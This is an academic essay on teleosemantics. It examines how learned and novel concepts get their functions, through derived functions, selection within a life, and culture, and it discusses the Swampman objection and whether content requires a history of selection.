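The weak point is the second premise. Suppose a simple swimming organism contains a chemical whose level rises in bright light. At first the chemical does nothing. Then mutations make it affect the organism's tail, so that some mutants turn towards the light when the level rises and others turn away. There is more food in the light, so the first group leaves more offspring. After many generations, the organisms still have this mechanism because it made their ancestors turn towards the light. There is now a producer, a consumer and a condition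 that explains the consumer's past success. But in the first mutants the chemical only caused the tail to move, and they did not use it *as a representation*. Brian Skyrms has studied mathematical models in which signals evolve from random behaviour in much this way, and Mann and Pain note that his framework has the same structure as Millikan's.

Wu anticipates something like this reply, and says that a physical description does not explain why the states it describes count as representations. That is true, but according to teleosemantics, they count as representations because they have a history with this structure. Hutto, Myin and Burge give reasons for rejecting this explanation. If those reasons fail, the explanation isn't circular, because the history can be described without mentioning content.

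Wu's argument is stronger if representing requires the third feature, a system's ability to register its own errors. The swimming organism cannot register that it has turned the wrong way, and a frog that swallows a pellet may never treat this as a mistake. A history of selection for useful responses would then not be enough for representation, and we would also need to explain how error correction arose. The songbird's comparison of its own song with the one it remembers may be a simple example of such correction. But Millikan and Neander do not accept this requirement. On their theories, an animal can misrepresent something without ever being able to find out.

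## Where do learned and newly formed thoughts get their functions?

A frog's prey detector has a long history of selection, but no gene spread because it helped anyone's ancestors think about smartphones. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, give the further examples of traffic lights and television celebrities. If a thought's content depends on its function, and its function depends on selection, it can seem that people should be unable to think about anything new. Philosophers call this the problem of novel contents.

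Combining old concepts solves part of the problem, as with John's desire to bury his phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau doubts that anyone had thought that old tables make good toothpicks until he wrote it down, but the thought could get its content from the concepts of a table and a toothpick. These concepts need functions too, however, and it is hard to believe that any gene spread because it gave people the concept of a toothpick. Teleosemanticists have looked for these functions in the mechanisms that form concepts, in the selection that may take place as an individual learns, and in the words and customs that people copy from each other.

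### Functions derived from a mechanism

Millikan's main example is a chameleon. Suppose that chameleons change colour to hide from predators, though real ones may also do it to signal to each other. One of them climbs onto a yellow and brown wicker chair, and its skin takes on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern can still have a function, as Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*:

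1. Earlier chameleons had mechanisms that rearranged the pigment in their skin, and selection favoured these mechanisms because they produced colours that matched the background. This chameleon's mechanism descends from them, so matching the background is its *direct* proper function.
2. This function is also *relational*. The mechanism does not have the function of producing any particular colour, only a colour that matches whatever the animal is sitting on.
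3. The chameleon is now sitting on the chair, which Millikan calls the *adaptor*. In this situation, the mechanism has the *adapted* proper function of producing a yellow and brown pattern.
4. The mechanism hides the chameleon by first producing a pattern. Hiding the chameleon is therefore a *derived* proper function of the pattern itself.

The pattern does not inherit every function of the mechanism. If the pigment cells also had the function of fighting infection, the pattern would not share it, because producing the pattern is not a step towards fighting infection. The pattern can also fail to perform its function. If something goes slightly wrong and the skin turns green, the green skin still has the function of hiding the chameleon. Millikan requires only that the process that produced the green skin was close enough to the one that worked in the past.

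Suppose Meera meets a new neighbour, Ana, and learns to recognise her face. Suppose also that humans evolved a mechanism for forming concepts of individual people, and that selection favoured it because people who recognised someone could use what they already knew about her. The mechanism's relational function is to form a concept of whichever person Meera has just met. Here Ana is the adaptor, so the mechanism's adapted function is to form a concept of Ana. The concept's derived function is to collect and store information about her. If Meera sees Ana's sister and applies the concept to her, Meera has made a mistake, even though none of Meera's ancestors ever met Ana.

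Garson objected in 2019 that derived functions do not extend very far. A bee's dance can indicate a new direction or distance because parts of it can vary, but no variation would make it about communism. Roloff attributes this limit to the dance rather than to derived functions. Bees evolved to indicate where nectar is, whereas a mechanism for forming concepts could have the function of producing a concept of whatever the person has just experienced. On this view, when someone first hears about democracy, democracy is the adaptor and the mechanism produces a concept of democracy.

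Roloff's conclusion that the problem of novel contents "just disappears" is premature, because someone who sees her first smartphone also sees a telephone, a piece of electronics and a black rectangle. To say which of these is the adaptor, we need to know more exactly what relation the mechanism is supposed to establish. Meera's case is easier because human ancestors plausibly benefited from keeping track of individuals. But if she has met Ana and Ana's twin on alternate days and taken them for one person, it is not obvious whom her concept is about. Derived functions explain how a new concept can have a function, but they leave much of the problem of indeterminacy unsolved.

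Another objection, from Capraru, is that Millikan has two theories of function instead of one, because direct functions depend on a thing's own history of selection, while derived functions depend on what some mechanism has recently done. Roloff answers that a derived function is just a relational function described together with its circumstances. For example, when we say that the yellow and brown pattern is supposed to hide the chameleon, we are saying what the pigment mechanism was selected for and where the animal is sitting. This answer seems good, and it implies that a mechanism without a function of its own cannot give functions to what it produces.

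### Selection within a life

Learning by trial and error can look like natural selection on a small scale. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, describes an animal that can run, jump or pull a lever. It tries these more or less at random, finds that pulling the lever produces a food pellet, and starts pulling it more often. The animal now pulls the lever because doing so produced food in the past. So the behaviour has the function of getting food, even if the species has never encountered a lever.

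Dretske applied the same idea to internal states, which he thought conditioning could recruit as causes of behavior. Suppose that the lever delivers food only when a light is on, and that a state in the animal's brain indicates that the light is on. At first the state has no effect on what the animal does. But pulling the lever brings food only when the state occurs, so conditioning gradually makes the state a cause of lever-pulling. This happens because the state indicates that the light is on, and the state thereby acquires the function of indicating that.

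According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske continued to hold that content must come from learning if it is to explain behaviour, even after he stopped requiring learning for determinate content. The lever example suggests why. Because the animal learned the response, what the state indicated helps explain why the state now makes *this* animal pull the lever. If the response were innate, what the state indicated would explain only why the animal's ancestors survived.

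It is less clear what learning selects. Millikan regards each pull of the lever as a copy of earlier ones. But Justine Kingsbury argues that selection, as opposed to mere sorting, requires things that reproduce and form lineages, and that such things are hard to find in learning. When someone accepts one of two hypotheses and discards the other, the accepted hypothesis outlasts its rival without reproducing.

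### Retention without copying

Garson agrees that trial and error may preserve one disposition at the expense of others without copying it, but he denies that functions require copying. On his generalised theory, an effect of a trait is its function if it helped the trait reproduce or persist better than others in the same population. He argues that anyone who accepts the usual etiological theory should accept this one. The usual theory is attractive because it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why traits exist and allows for malfunction. Differential retention has the same advantages, so insisting on copying would be arbitrary.

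The argument has less force for someone who accepts the etiological theory for another reason. Garson considers the suggestion that biologists who say a trait has a function sometimes just mean that it evolved by natural selection. If so, the usual theory may fit their usage better than his. He replies that whether biologists mean this is controversial.

Garson applies his theory mainly to synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. Brains keep some synapses and lose others. A synapse that survives may help its neuron get the nutrients to form more synapses, but Garson and Papineau do not regard the new synapses as copies of it. They compare this to a woman who enjoys her first child so much that she has a second. The first child helps cause the second but is not its parent.

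Their example is a rat in a new place that contains red things, which are edible, and blue things, which are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue. Each has a synapse on a third neuron, which makes the rat feed. They argue as follows:

1. When the rat approaches a red thing, the first neuron's synapse causes it to feed, and it gets food.
2. When it approaches a blue thing, the second neuron's synapse causes it to feed, and it gets nothing.
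3. Suppose that, as a result, the first synapse survives and the second disappears.
4. The first synapse has outlasted the other because it caused useful feeding, so causing feeding is its function.
5. Feeding is useful only if there is something edible, so this is what the synapse's activity represents.

The last step relies on a theory like Millikan's or Papineau's. On Neander's theory, the activity represents something red, because that is what the neuron can respond to. If the rat later bites a red bead, it has misrepresented the bead on Millikan's or Papineau's theory, but not on Neander's. Either way, selection within the rat's life has given the neuron's activity a content that need not have mattered to any of the rat's ancestors.

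The example is simple, but Garson and Papineau think the same reasoning applies to long pathways and groups of synapses. They also reject Cao's argument that a single neuron's signal is too limited to be about distant things. They reply that the system that ultimately uses the signal makes the rat feed, and this system needs food to be there. Their reply depends on treating that whole system as the consumer, but the immediate consumer is the next neuron, and it is hard to say without further argument which of the two should determine the content.

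### Rocks, moths and muscle fibres

Kingsbury thinks that if functions did not require copying, far too many things would have them. Hard rocks on a beach persist because their hardness makes them wear away more slowly than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of rocks.

One way to exclude the rocks on the beach is to require cumulative selection, in which later improvements build on earlier ones, as in the evolution of the eye. However, Garson and Papineau doubt that functions always require it. Dark moths made up a small fraction of Manchester's peppered moths in the 1840s and more than 90% by the 1890s, largely because of industrial pollution. This was simply a change in how common one colour was, but most people would say that the dark wings have the function of camouflage.

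The distinction between synapses and rocks therefore depends mostly on Garson's requirement that the members of a population affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. Garson and Papineau think synapses can meet this requirement by competing with each other, whereas how fast one rock erodes doesn't affect the others.

But on many beaches, waves grind rocks together, and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. These rocks affect each other's chances of lasting, yet their hardness has no function. Garson could require competition for something in limited supply, such as a place on a neuron. That would exclude the rocks, but perhaps not the ball bearings in Schaffner's imaginary machine, which could compete for a limited number of gaps. Roloff, who is not trying to refute Garson's theory, thinks its greatest difficulty is showing that neural selection takes place within a definite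 population.

### Does the brain select or only strengthen?

Garson and Papineau support their account with research on dopamine, a chemical that neurons use to signal to each other. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly apply an electric current to certain parts of their own brains. Witten and colleagues (2011) later found that rats would repeatedly stimulate their own dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain.

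According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons signal a "reward prediction error", which is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. If a rat expects one pellet and gets three, the error is 2, and the neurons fire in a burst. If it gets the one it expected, the error is 0. Garson and Papineau describe it as plausible, though less well understood, that the burst then strengthens only the synapses involved in the rewarded behaviour. These synapses probably connect the prefrontal cortex with the nucleus accumbens, a region that influences what the animal does.

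This is good evidence that rewards can change behaviour through dopamine, but it does not show that synapses undergo selection. Suppose the rat's "red" and "blue" synapses both start with a strength of 1, and finding food raises the strength of the red one to 3. The rat will now be keener to eat red things. But the blue synapse still exists, as strong as before, so neither has outlasted the other. If strengthening is enough to give a synapse a function, Garson's definition in terms of retention needs to change. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues describe dopamine as affecting the "level of competition" in part of the brain, but the competition may be between possible actions, not between synapses that survive or disappear.

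The development of the nervous system provides better evidence of selection. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons have synapses on each muscle fibre, but within several weeks only one does. This is clearly differential retention, and Garson and Papineau would say that the surviving synapse has acquired a function. But the example does not show that the synapse survived because it moved the muscle in a way useful to the rat. In zebrafish, where neurons from the eye compete for places in the brain, a successful neuron can also grow new branches and make new connections. Garson and Papineau suggest that this could lead to further rounds of competition, and so cumulative selection.

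It is uncertain whether anything is selected in the clearest cases of learning. Other cases clearly involve selection, but it is uncertain whether usefulness decides what survives in them. Further experiments could settle this by following individual synapses during learning. They would need to show that some synapses disappear *because* others produced a reward.

Shea's theory depends less on whether learning removes synapses or only strengthens them. He allows learning to help make an outcome a task function by stabilising it, provided that the system produces the outcome robustly. If the rat can get food from different starting points, and does so because similar behaviour brought it food before, then getting food can be one of its task functions. In either case, we can find this out by studying the rat's behaviour and training, though we would still have to look inside the rat to find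 out which of its states explain its success.

### Do we need both kinds of function?

Some learning does not depend on the effects of what is learned. If a dog often hears a bell before food arrives, connections form between the neurons that respond to the bell and those that respond to food, simply because these neurons are active together. Garson and Papineau accept that the new connections represent that food will follow the bell, and that their function must be derived. Dogs evolved a mechanism whose function is to form connections that match whatever regularities the dogs encounter.

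Learning from rewards also depends on a mechanism that evolved, so perhaps its products have derived functions too. Garson and Papineau admit that in all familiar cases this would give the same functions as their own account. But they think that addictive drugs show why derived functions are not enough:

1. The mechanism for learning from rewards has the function of producing behaviour that has led to biologically valuable results, such as getting food.
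2. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine cause dopamine release without any such result, and so strengthen the behaviour that led to taking the drug.
3. It is natural to say that this behaviour has the function of getting the drug.
4. This function can't derive from the function in step 1.
5. So selection during an individual's life can create functions by itself.

Roloff rejects the fourth step because derived functions do not require a mechanism to work in a completely Normal way. False beliefs, for example, have derived functions even though something went wrong in producing them. The drug strengthens synapses in nearly the same way as food does, so the synapses it strengthens can have derived functions too.

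This shows that the behaviour can have *some* derived function, but it may not be the one that Garson and Papineau have in mind. On their account, a smoker's search that leads to a cigarette has done what it is for. If the search gets its function from the learning mechanism's function, it seems to have failed, because it was supposed to lead to something biologically valuable. Roloff could say that the mechanism also has the more immediate function of making an animal repeat whatever led to dopamine release. Whether the search failed therefore depends on how we describe the mechanism's functions, so the example is not a strong reason to prefer either account.

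More importantly, the accounts differ in when functions appear. Roloff points out that a thing can have a derived function without having been selected itself. Meera's concept can be about Ana from their first meeting, and a new desire can have a function before anyone has satisfied it. On the account based on selection within a life, the rat's synapse has no such function until it has helped the rat to feed. Derived functions are therefore better suited to explaining a person's first thought about something. But they require a mechanism that already has a function, so the choice between the accounts could matter a great deal for a learner that did not evolve.

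### Testing a concept for consistency

A rat's response to red things is far simpler than a concept. Garson and Papineau use Millikan's recent work on "unitrackers" to suggest how selection might work for concepts. Unitrackers are mechanisms for recognising the same thing again, and each is paired with a unicept of the kind Fred used to keep track of his neighbour. Millikan thinks people keep a new unitracker if it leads to consistent judgements, and change or discard it if it leads to contradictions.

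Suppose someone's unitracker responds to both cotton candy and fibreglass insulation. He eats cotton candy and judges that this stuff is sweet, and later eats fibreglass and judges that this stuff is not sweet. The contradiction gives him a reason to look more closely and perhaps to form two concepts instead of one. Similarly, if Meera seems to remember both that Ana plays the violin and that Ana has never touched one, she may discover that Ana has a twin.

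But if people keep unitrackers because they produce consistent judgements, why is their function to track something in the world and not just to produce consistent judgements? Consistency seems to explain directly why a unitracker survives, so it is not a mere side effect like the thumping of the heart. Millikan calls consistency a "proxy", and could reply that people evolved to test for it because consistent judgements are usually about one real thing. This reply is plausible, but it makes the unitracker's function depend on the function of the mechanism that tests it. So even if learning selects concepts, we may still need derived functions to explain what they are about.

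### Words and customs

People also copy things from each other. They knock before opening a door partly because earlier knocks warned the people inside, so the custom has the function of warning them. Millikan thinks words get functions in a similar way. When someone shouts "Snake!", people nearby look down and step back. Speakers keep using the word because hearers respond like this, and hearers keep responding because there is a snake often enough. If people shouted it at random, hearers would learn to ignore it, and speakers would have little reason to use it. Millikan calls an effect that keeps speakers using a word and hearers responding to it the word's *stabilising function*.

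A speaker can use a word for an unusual purpose, such as getting a seat in the shade, but the word keeps its usual function, just as a chair does when someone stands on it. The word's function depends on a history of use, and nobody had to intend it, whereas a smartphone's function comes at least partly from its designers' intentions.

Papineau describes another way culture can confer functions. Some of what children learn from their parents helps them survive and have children of their own. Suppose that some families teach their children to tell a poisonous root from an edible one, and that more of these children survive. The way of thinking these families pass on can then have the function of distinguishing the two roots, even if the families do not differ genetically from others. Natural selection still acts on people here, but they inherit the useful trait by learning it. A word, by contrast,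 can spread from speaker to speaker without anyone having more children.

Culture may therefore help explain how someone can have a concept of a smartphone before she has seen one. She learns the word from people who use it to pass on information about smartphones, and her concept can acquire the function of storing that information. Other people's use of the word also helps establish that her concept is about smartphones and not black rectangles, which was unclear when we considered only what she had seen.

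A rumour may spread because it is exciting rather than because it is true, and its function, as something people copy, would then seem to be to excite them. Papineau discusses a similar problem about beliefs. He supposes, without vouching for the psychology, that most people overestimate their social standing and that this usefully makes them more enterprising. He proposes that such a belief has two functions, and that its content depends only on its function of guiding action towards whatever the person wants. Likewise, the content of a rumour could depend on the functions of its words and how they are combined, whatever makes the rumour spread.

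A further difficulty is that most words affect what hearers do by affecting what they think. "Snake!" might work by making people step back, but "smartphone" usually works by giving them thoughts about smartphones. If the word gets its function from these thoughts, the thoughts can't all get their content from the word. Some must get it from elsewhere, such as the functions of the mechanisms that formed them. People could then get new concepts from words, and these concepts could give them a use for more words.

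## Would a creature with no history have thoughts?

People can think about new things because they rely on older things, such as a mechanism for forming concepts or a word that others already use. A creature that came into existence by accident would have nothing older to rely on. Many philosophers find it obvious that such a creature could still think, and take this to refute teleosemantics.

### Davidson's story

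In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes it. The bolt destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to greet his friends in English and write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

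Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and can't mean what Davidson means by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds he makes and has no thoughts.

Davidson wanted to know how people can be sure what they think if their thoughts depend partly on things outside them. He was not discussing teleosemantics. Hilary Putnam had argued that the meanings of words depend on such things. In his example, Twin Earth has a different substance that looks just like water, and someone there who says "water" refers to that substance, even if she is physically just like someone on Earth who refers to water. Davidson's story makes a similar point about a speaker's past. He added in a footnote that a thing created by accident could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the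 right causal history.

Millikan had described an accidental double in 1984 and also denied that it would have beliefs. But she explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson's main concern was the double's lack of a personal past, while hers was its lack of an evolutionary past.

Christopher Boorse raised a similar objection to etiological theories of function in 1976, before either story appeared. He imagined discovering that the whole lion species had sprung into existence by chance. It seems wrong to say that these lions' hearts would have no function, even though no earlier hearts had helped any lion survive.

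### The argument against teleosemantics

Although Davidson reached the same verdict as teleosemantics, critics of the theory use his story to argue that the verdict is wrong:

1. According to teleosemantics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the contents of mental states depend at least partly on functions. Without functions of the relevant kind, there is no content.
2. These functions come from a history of selection.
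3. When Swampman first appears, no part of him has such a history.
4. So if teleosemantics is true, none of his states has content.
5. But some of his states do have content.
6. So teleosemantics is false.

Some theorists reject the second premise and look for functions that don't depend on history. Those who keep it must deny that Swampman's states have content, or explain why his case doesn't matter.

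Both sides agree that Swampman behaves just as Davidson would have, and that he has no real memories, since nobody can remember living in a house without having lived there. The talk *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes it as generally accepted that he has no concept of Davidson's mother, whom he has never encountered. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, similarly allows that a swamp copy of himself might be unable to think about his wife or about Nelson's Column. These limits on memory and thought follow from the common view that remembering something, or thinking about a particular person or object, requires the right causal connection with it, so they do not help decide whether teleosemantics is true.

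They disagree about whether *any* of Swampman's states is true or false. Papineau admits that it would seem odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in. Similarly, if Swampman jumps back from a twisted root just as Davidson would have jumped back from a snake, it is natural to say that he has mistaken the root for a snake. But teleosemantics implies that he made no mistake, because he represented nothing.

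Critics might say that Swampman's dispositions determine what he is thinking about. For example, he is disposed to react in a special way to Davidson's wife. But Millikan points out that Swampman may also react this way to her sister in the garden, and never find out who it was. If we consider how he *would* react in other situations, we have to decide which situations count. In some, Davidson's wife is wearing a disguise designed to fool him, or a woman from Australia who looks just like her has moved to town. For Davidson, we could appeal to the conditions in which he learned to recognise his wife, but Swampman never learned to recognise her.

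This is the disjunction problem again. If nothing in Swampman's past gives his state the content "snake" rather than "snake or twisted root", anyone who thinks he was mistaken has to explain what does. But a critic can be confident that Swampman has thoughts without yet having a theory of what determines their content.

### Accidental cars and models

Fred Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts by imagining that a whirlwind happens to assemble an exact copy of his Toyota Tercel. According to Dretske, the copy's fuel gauge does not represent how much fuel is in the tank, because it does not have the function of indicating this. Nobody put the gauge there to show anything, so if we are inclined to call it broken when the needle is stuck at "empty" and the tank is full, we are probably misled by its similarity to gauges that people designed. Perhaps we attribute thoughts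 to Swampman for a similar reason.

The example shows that appearances can mislead us about functions, but it shows little about thoughts. A fuel gauge borrows its content from its designers and users, so we should expect a gauge with neither to have none. Thoughts are supposed to have original content, and the dispute is over whether original content requires a history.

*Teleosemantics and Swampman* tries to close this gap by comparing the brain to a machine that makes models. The machine takes in a hat, makes a mould of it and produces a small plastic copy. The copy is a model of that particular hat because the machine made it from that hat. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob is not a model of Elvis. The talk argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, builds models of the world from what a person encounters. On this view, Swampman's brain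 is like the blob because it matches Davidson's house only by luck.

We could still predict what Swampman will do by treating this match as if it were representation. We might say that he opened a door because he expected to see his mother. The talk calls this "content by fiat", and it would explain why describing Swampman as thinking is so natural even if he isn't. However, the explanation depends on a particular theory of how the cortex learns, and that theory could be wrong.

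### Real kinds

Millikan and Neander reply that intuition does not determine what belongs to a scientific kind. Millikan defines a "real kind" as a group about which many fairly reliable generalisations hold for a good reason. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs inherited their genes from common ancestors and selection has kept them similar. The essence of a real kind is whatever explains why its members are alike, which is inner constitution in the case of gold and shared history in the case of a species.

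Swampman and Davidson belong to the same real kind, because they have the same inner constitution. If Davidson speaks French with an accent, we can infer that Swampman does too. Davidson and you also belong to the same real kind, the human species. Millikan argues that it does not follow that you and Swampman do, and illustrates this with an argument:

1. Humans generally have a salivation reflex, so Davidson probably has one.
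2. Davidson has one, so Swampman probably has one.
3. So, because humans generally have a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one.

Millikan accepts this logic, but nothing causally connects what humans in general are like to what Swampman is like. Common ancestry and selection keep humans similar to each other. Nothing keeps accidental creatures similar to humans, so one could just as easily imagine them at any point between a human and a starfish. Millikan concludes that human psychology is not about Swampman. She thinks belief and thought are the same sort of kind as the human species, so Swampman has no beliefs or thoughts.

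Neander appeals to the way biologists define species, which excludes Swampman from *Homo sapiens*. Millikan agrees about the biology but asks why it should matter what biologists call him. The dispute could be verbal, like William James's dispute over whether a man who circles a tree has gone round a squirrel that always keeps its belly towards him. She answers that a kind including Swampman and all humans would be useless to science, since only coincidence would unite its members.

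This is convincing about whether Swampman is human, but less so about whether he thinks. An intelligent alien would not be human either, but on Millikan's own theory it could have thoughts if it had a suitable history of its own. So thinkers do not have to share an ancestry. To exclude Swampman, Millikan needs a reason to believe that thinkers are united by having *some* history of selection rather than by how their brains or other parts are now organised.

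### Is belief like water?

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson argued in 1997 that people don't care about the history of their mental states. For example, a patient might lose the ability to form certain beliefs and regain it when surgeons replace part of her brain with a silicon implant. She might later learn that the implant was a perfect replica of the one engineers had designed, and that it had formed overnight out of stray molecules. It would be absurd for her to complain, because the implant does everything she wanted.

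Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), reports a more disturbing version from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, who asked whether it is all right to kill and eat Swamppeople if they have no beliefs or desires. Papineau considered replying that they might still be conscious, but most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On this ordinary view, killing a person is worse because people make plans and form relationships, and creatures without contentful states could do neither.

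Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a scientific reduction, like the theory that water is H2O. People first identified water as a colourless, tasteless liquid that is good to drink, and chemists then discovered that this liquid is H2O. Likewise, people identify beliefs by the role they play in behaviour, and according to teleosemantics, the states that play this role in the actual world have a history of selection. A traveller dying of thirst in an alien desert would drink a liquid that was just like water but had a different composition, and this would not show that water isn't H2O. In the same way, the patient's indifference shows that she cares about what beliefs do, but it does not show that actual beliefs lack a history of selection.

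On this view, Swamppeople could threaten the theory only if they actually existed. If there were many of them, it would be false that the states playing the role of beliefs have been selected.

The reply avoids the objection by claiming less. In 2001, Papineau left open whether Swampman would have beliefs. He thought this depended on whether "belief" always refers to the kind of state that plays the role of belief in our world, or to whatever plays that role in the situation we are imagining. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answered in 2002 that this made teleosemantics hardly different from a form of functionalism. They seem right, because if a state without a history could be a belief, it is hard to see how history could be what makes one of our own states a belief. By 2022, Papineau had come to hold that Swampman definitely would not represent anything.

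### Schulte's objection and Papineau's answer

Peter Schulte argued in 2020 that mental content is not like water. Being H2O is what makes something water because it explains how water behaves. People also had to investigate the world to learn that water covers 71% of the Earth, but this is not what makes it water. A history of selection does not seem to explain how beliefs behave now, since Swampman's states behave the same way without one. The explanation should therefore appeal to something Swampman and Davidson share, such as the structure of their brains.

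Schulte suggested that teleosemanticists could do better by starting from the everyday idea that a false belief falls short of a standard, and using selection to explain that standard. Papineau objects that if the standard is that people really ought to believe truths, selection can't explain it, because the fact that something evolved for a purpose doesn't mean anyone ought to use it for that purpose. If the standard is weaker, like the one that makes it "incorrect" to wear socks with sandals, theories that don't appeal to history can explain it too.

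Papineau's own answer is that the essence of a kind does not have to explain why each member has its features. It has to explain why the features occur together in so many different members. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The members of a natural kind share many features that do not cause each other. For example, horses have manes and uncloven hooves, but neither causes the other.
2. Features that regularly occur together without causing each other must have a common cause. This common cause is the essence of the kind.
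3. Systems that represent things also share many features. For instance, they typically recognise the same thing from different angles, use simpler representations to produce more complex ones, and improve through learning.
4. These systems evolved many times in different lineages, as eyes did, so they do not share the features because of a common ancestor.
5. They share them because similar selective pressures made animals better at fitting their behaviour to their circumstances.
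6. So the essence of representation is having been selected for this purpose.

Papineau compares representation with the category of aerial insectivores, which includes swallows, dragonflies and some bats. Selection equipped them all to catch insects in flight, and he claims that nothing can be an aerial insectivore unless such selection has shaped it.

This answers Schulte's claim that only something intrinsic could be the essence of representation. But whatever explains why a set of features is common probably doesn't have to be what makes something a member of the kind. If lightning produced a copy of a swallow, and the copy spent the afternoon catching and eating flies, it would be strange to deny that it was an insectivore. Papineau also concedes that selective history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today. If a frog's state means that there is an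 insect in a certain place, we can predict that snapping there will succeed when the insect is there, whatever happened to the frog's ancestors.

### The first mutant

Papineau's reply to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson relied on Swamppeople being imaginary. Some critics respond that evolution produces actual creatures in a similar position. One example comes from the swimming organisms discussed earlier. The first one whose light-sensitive chemical made her turn towards the light passed this useful mechanism on to her offspring.

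In the offspring, the mechanism exists partly because it was useful before, so it has at least the beginning of a history of selection, which it lacks in their mother. Mother and offspring swim in the same way, but according to teleosemantics the chemical could represent something in the offspring and not in the mother. Every innate kind of representation presumably had a first owner, so there must have been many such cases.

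Critics are right that teleosemanticists can't dismiss these cases as imaginary. However, the verdict that the chemical means nothing at first is easier to accept than the same verdict about Swampman's thoughts. Few people have strong intuitions about what a chemical in a simple swimming organism means, and it is not absurd that a new mechanism has no function until it has been useful. Selection also takes more than one birth, so the chemical would probably acquire its content gradually.

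### Do explanations need history?

Another recent argument does not assume that Swampman has thoughts. It uses him to test whether cognitive scientists need histories of selection when they explain behaviour by appealing to representations. Suppose that one laboratory studies Davidson and another studies Swampman, and that neither knows which of them it has. Both test their subject's memory, record his brain activity and model how he finds his way around a building. The argument is:

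1. The two laboratories would do equally well at explaining these abilities, and would use representations in the same way.
2. Swampman has no history of selection.
3. So these explanations do not depend on a history of selection for their success.
4. If we should define representation by its role in scientific explanations, we should not define it in terms of such a history.

Millikan's reply about real kinds doesn't work here, because the argument never claims that Swampman belongs to the same kind as Davidson. Ewert's strips of card helped to show which features of worms toads respond to, even though the strips were not real worms. Similarly, if an animal can still perform a task after losing part of its brain, researchers have some reason to think it did not use that part, though they also have to check that no other part has taken over. It is hard to see what could have taken over from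 history in Swampman's case.

A teleosemanticist could object that the laboratory studying Swampman would be wrong, for example, to report that his visual system is working properly, because on Millikan's theory nothing in Swampman works either properly or improperly. But the laboratory's predictions would be just as accurate as if the report were true. Selection helps explain why humans have visual systems, but that is a different question from how a visual system guides someone through a building.

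The best reply is probably that history is needed to choose between contents. Researchers in each laboratory might find a state that could mean either "face" or "face-like shape". On this view, Davidson's history makes one description correct, even if nobody in either laboratory investigates it. But critics could answer that if both descriptions predict and explain his behaviour equally well, cognitive scientists don't need to choose. This makes the argument harder to answer than the original objection, because critics who make it accept that science, not intuition, should decide what representation is.

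### Consciousness

If Swampman stubs his toe on a root, it is natural to think it hurts. Many people assume that what an experience is like depends only on the present state of the brain. If so, Swampman's experiences would be exactly like the ones Davidson would have had.

Teleosemanticists could say that Swampman has experiences without content. But some experiences seem to show the world as being a certain way. Suppose Swampman has an experience just like one Davidson would have when looking at a ripe tomato. If there is no tomato, it is natural to call the experience misleading, but an experience without content can't mislead.

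The problem is sharper for philosophers who think that what an experience is like just *is* a certain sort of content. They can't accept both of the following claims:

- What an experience is like depends only on the present state of the brain.
- The content of an experience depends on history.

Dretske accepts that the content of experience depends on history, and therefore denies that Swampman has any conscious experiences. Michael Tye, who has a similar theory of experience, at first thought that Swampman would be conscious but later agreed with Dretske. In 2001, Papineau suggested that Swampman could be conscious even if he had no beliefs or desires with content, setting aside theories that tie consciousness closely to representation.

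Both positions have problems. Suppose a mutant is the first animal with a state that, on Dretske's theory, becomes a feeling of pain only in her offspring. She pulls away from hot things exactly as they do, so it is hard to see how feeling pain makes any difference to what animals do, or why it would have evolved. Someone who thinks Swampman is conscious but has no contentful states must say that his experience is just like seeing a tomato, yet does not represent a tomato or anything else. This might be believable of an itch, but is much harder to believe of vision.

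Anyone confident that experience depends only on the present brain, and that visual experience has content by its nature, has a strong reason to reject teleosemantics. But the claim about the brain is hard to test by experiment, because everyone whose experiences we can study also has a history.

### When would Swampman start to think?

If only natural selection over generations can confer functions, Swampman will never have thoughts, although his distant descendants might. If learning can confer functions too, he could start having thoughts quite soon. Suppose he walks into a cottage with two unmarked taps and scalds his hand under the left one. After a few more tries, he uses the right tap whenever he is thirsty. Some state in his brain now guides his hand to that tap because doing so has led to cold water.

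On Dretske's theory, learning may have recruited this state to indicate where the cold water is. Garson and Papineau could agree if the learning involved selection between synapses, and Shea also holds that learning can give a system a task function. Swampman might therefore soon have a true belief about a tap, even though the state that makes him say "Paris is in France" would still have no content.

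Under Millikan's stricter theory, time alone would not give Swampman thoughts. His learning mechanisms have no evolved functions, so they can't give derived functions to what they produce. Millikan allows that a repeated behaviour can get a function by being a copy of earlier successes, but she thinks reference requires an evolutionary history, because that history determines how a person's experiences fix what her thoughts are about.

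If learning counts as the relevant kind of history, the verdict about Swampman is less extreme, because he would lack thoughts only for his first few hours, not for life. Critics can still object that he seems to have thoughts in his first minute. Also, nothing noticeable about him would change when one of his states first acquired content.

More importantly, if Swampman could acquire content by learning, a thinker would need a history of selection but would not need ancestors or evolved learning mechanisms. A network whose weights (the strengths of its connections) arose by chance might then also be able to acquire content by learning. But Swampman is a living thing that needs water and can burn his hand, so his case doesn't settle whether something that is not alive could acquire content this way.

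## Can there be functions and content without a history of selection?

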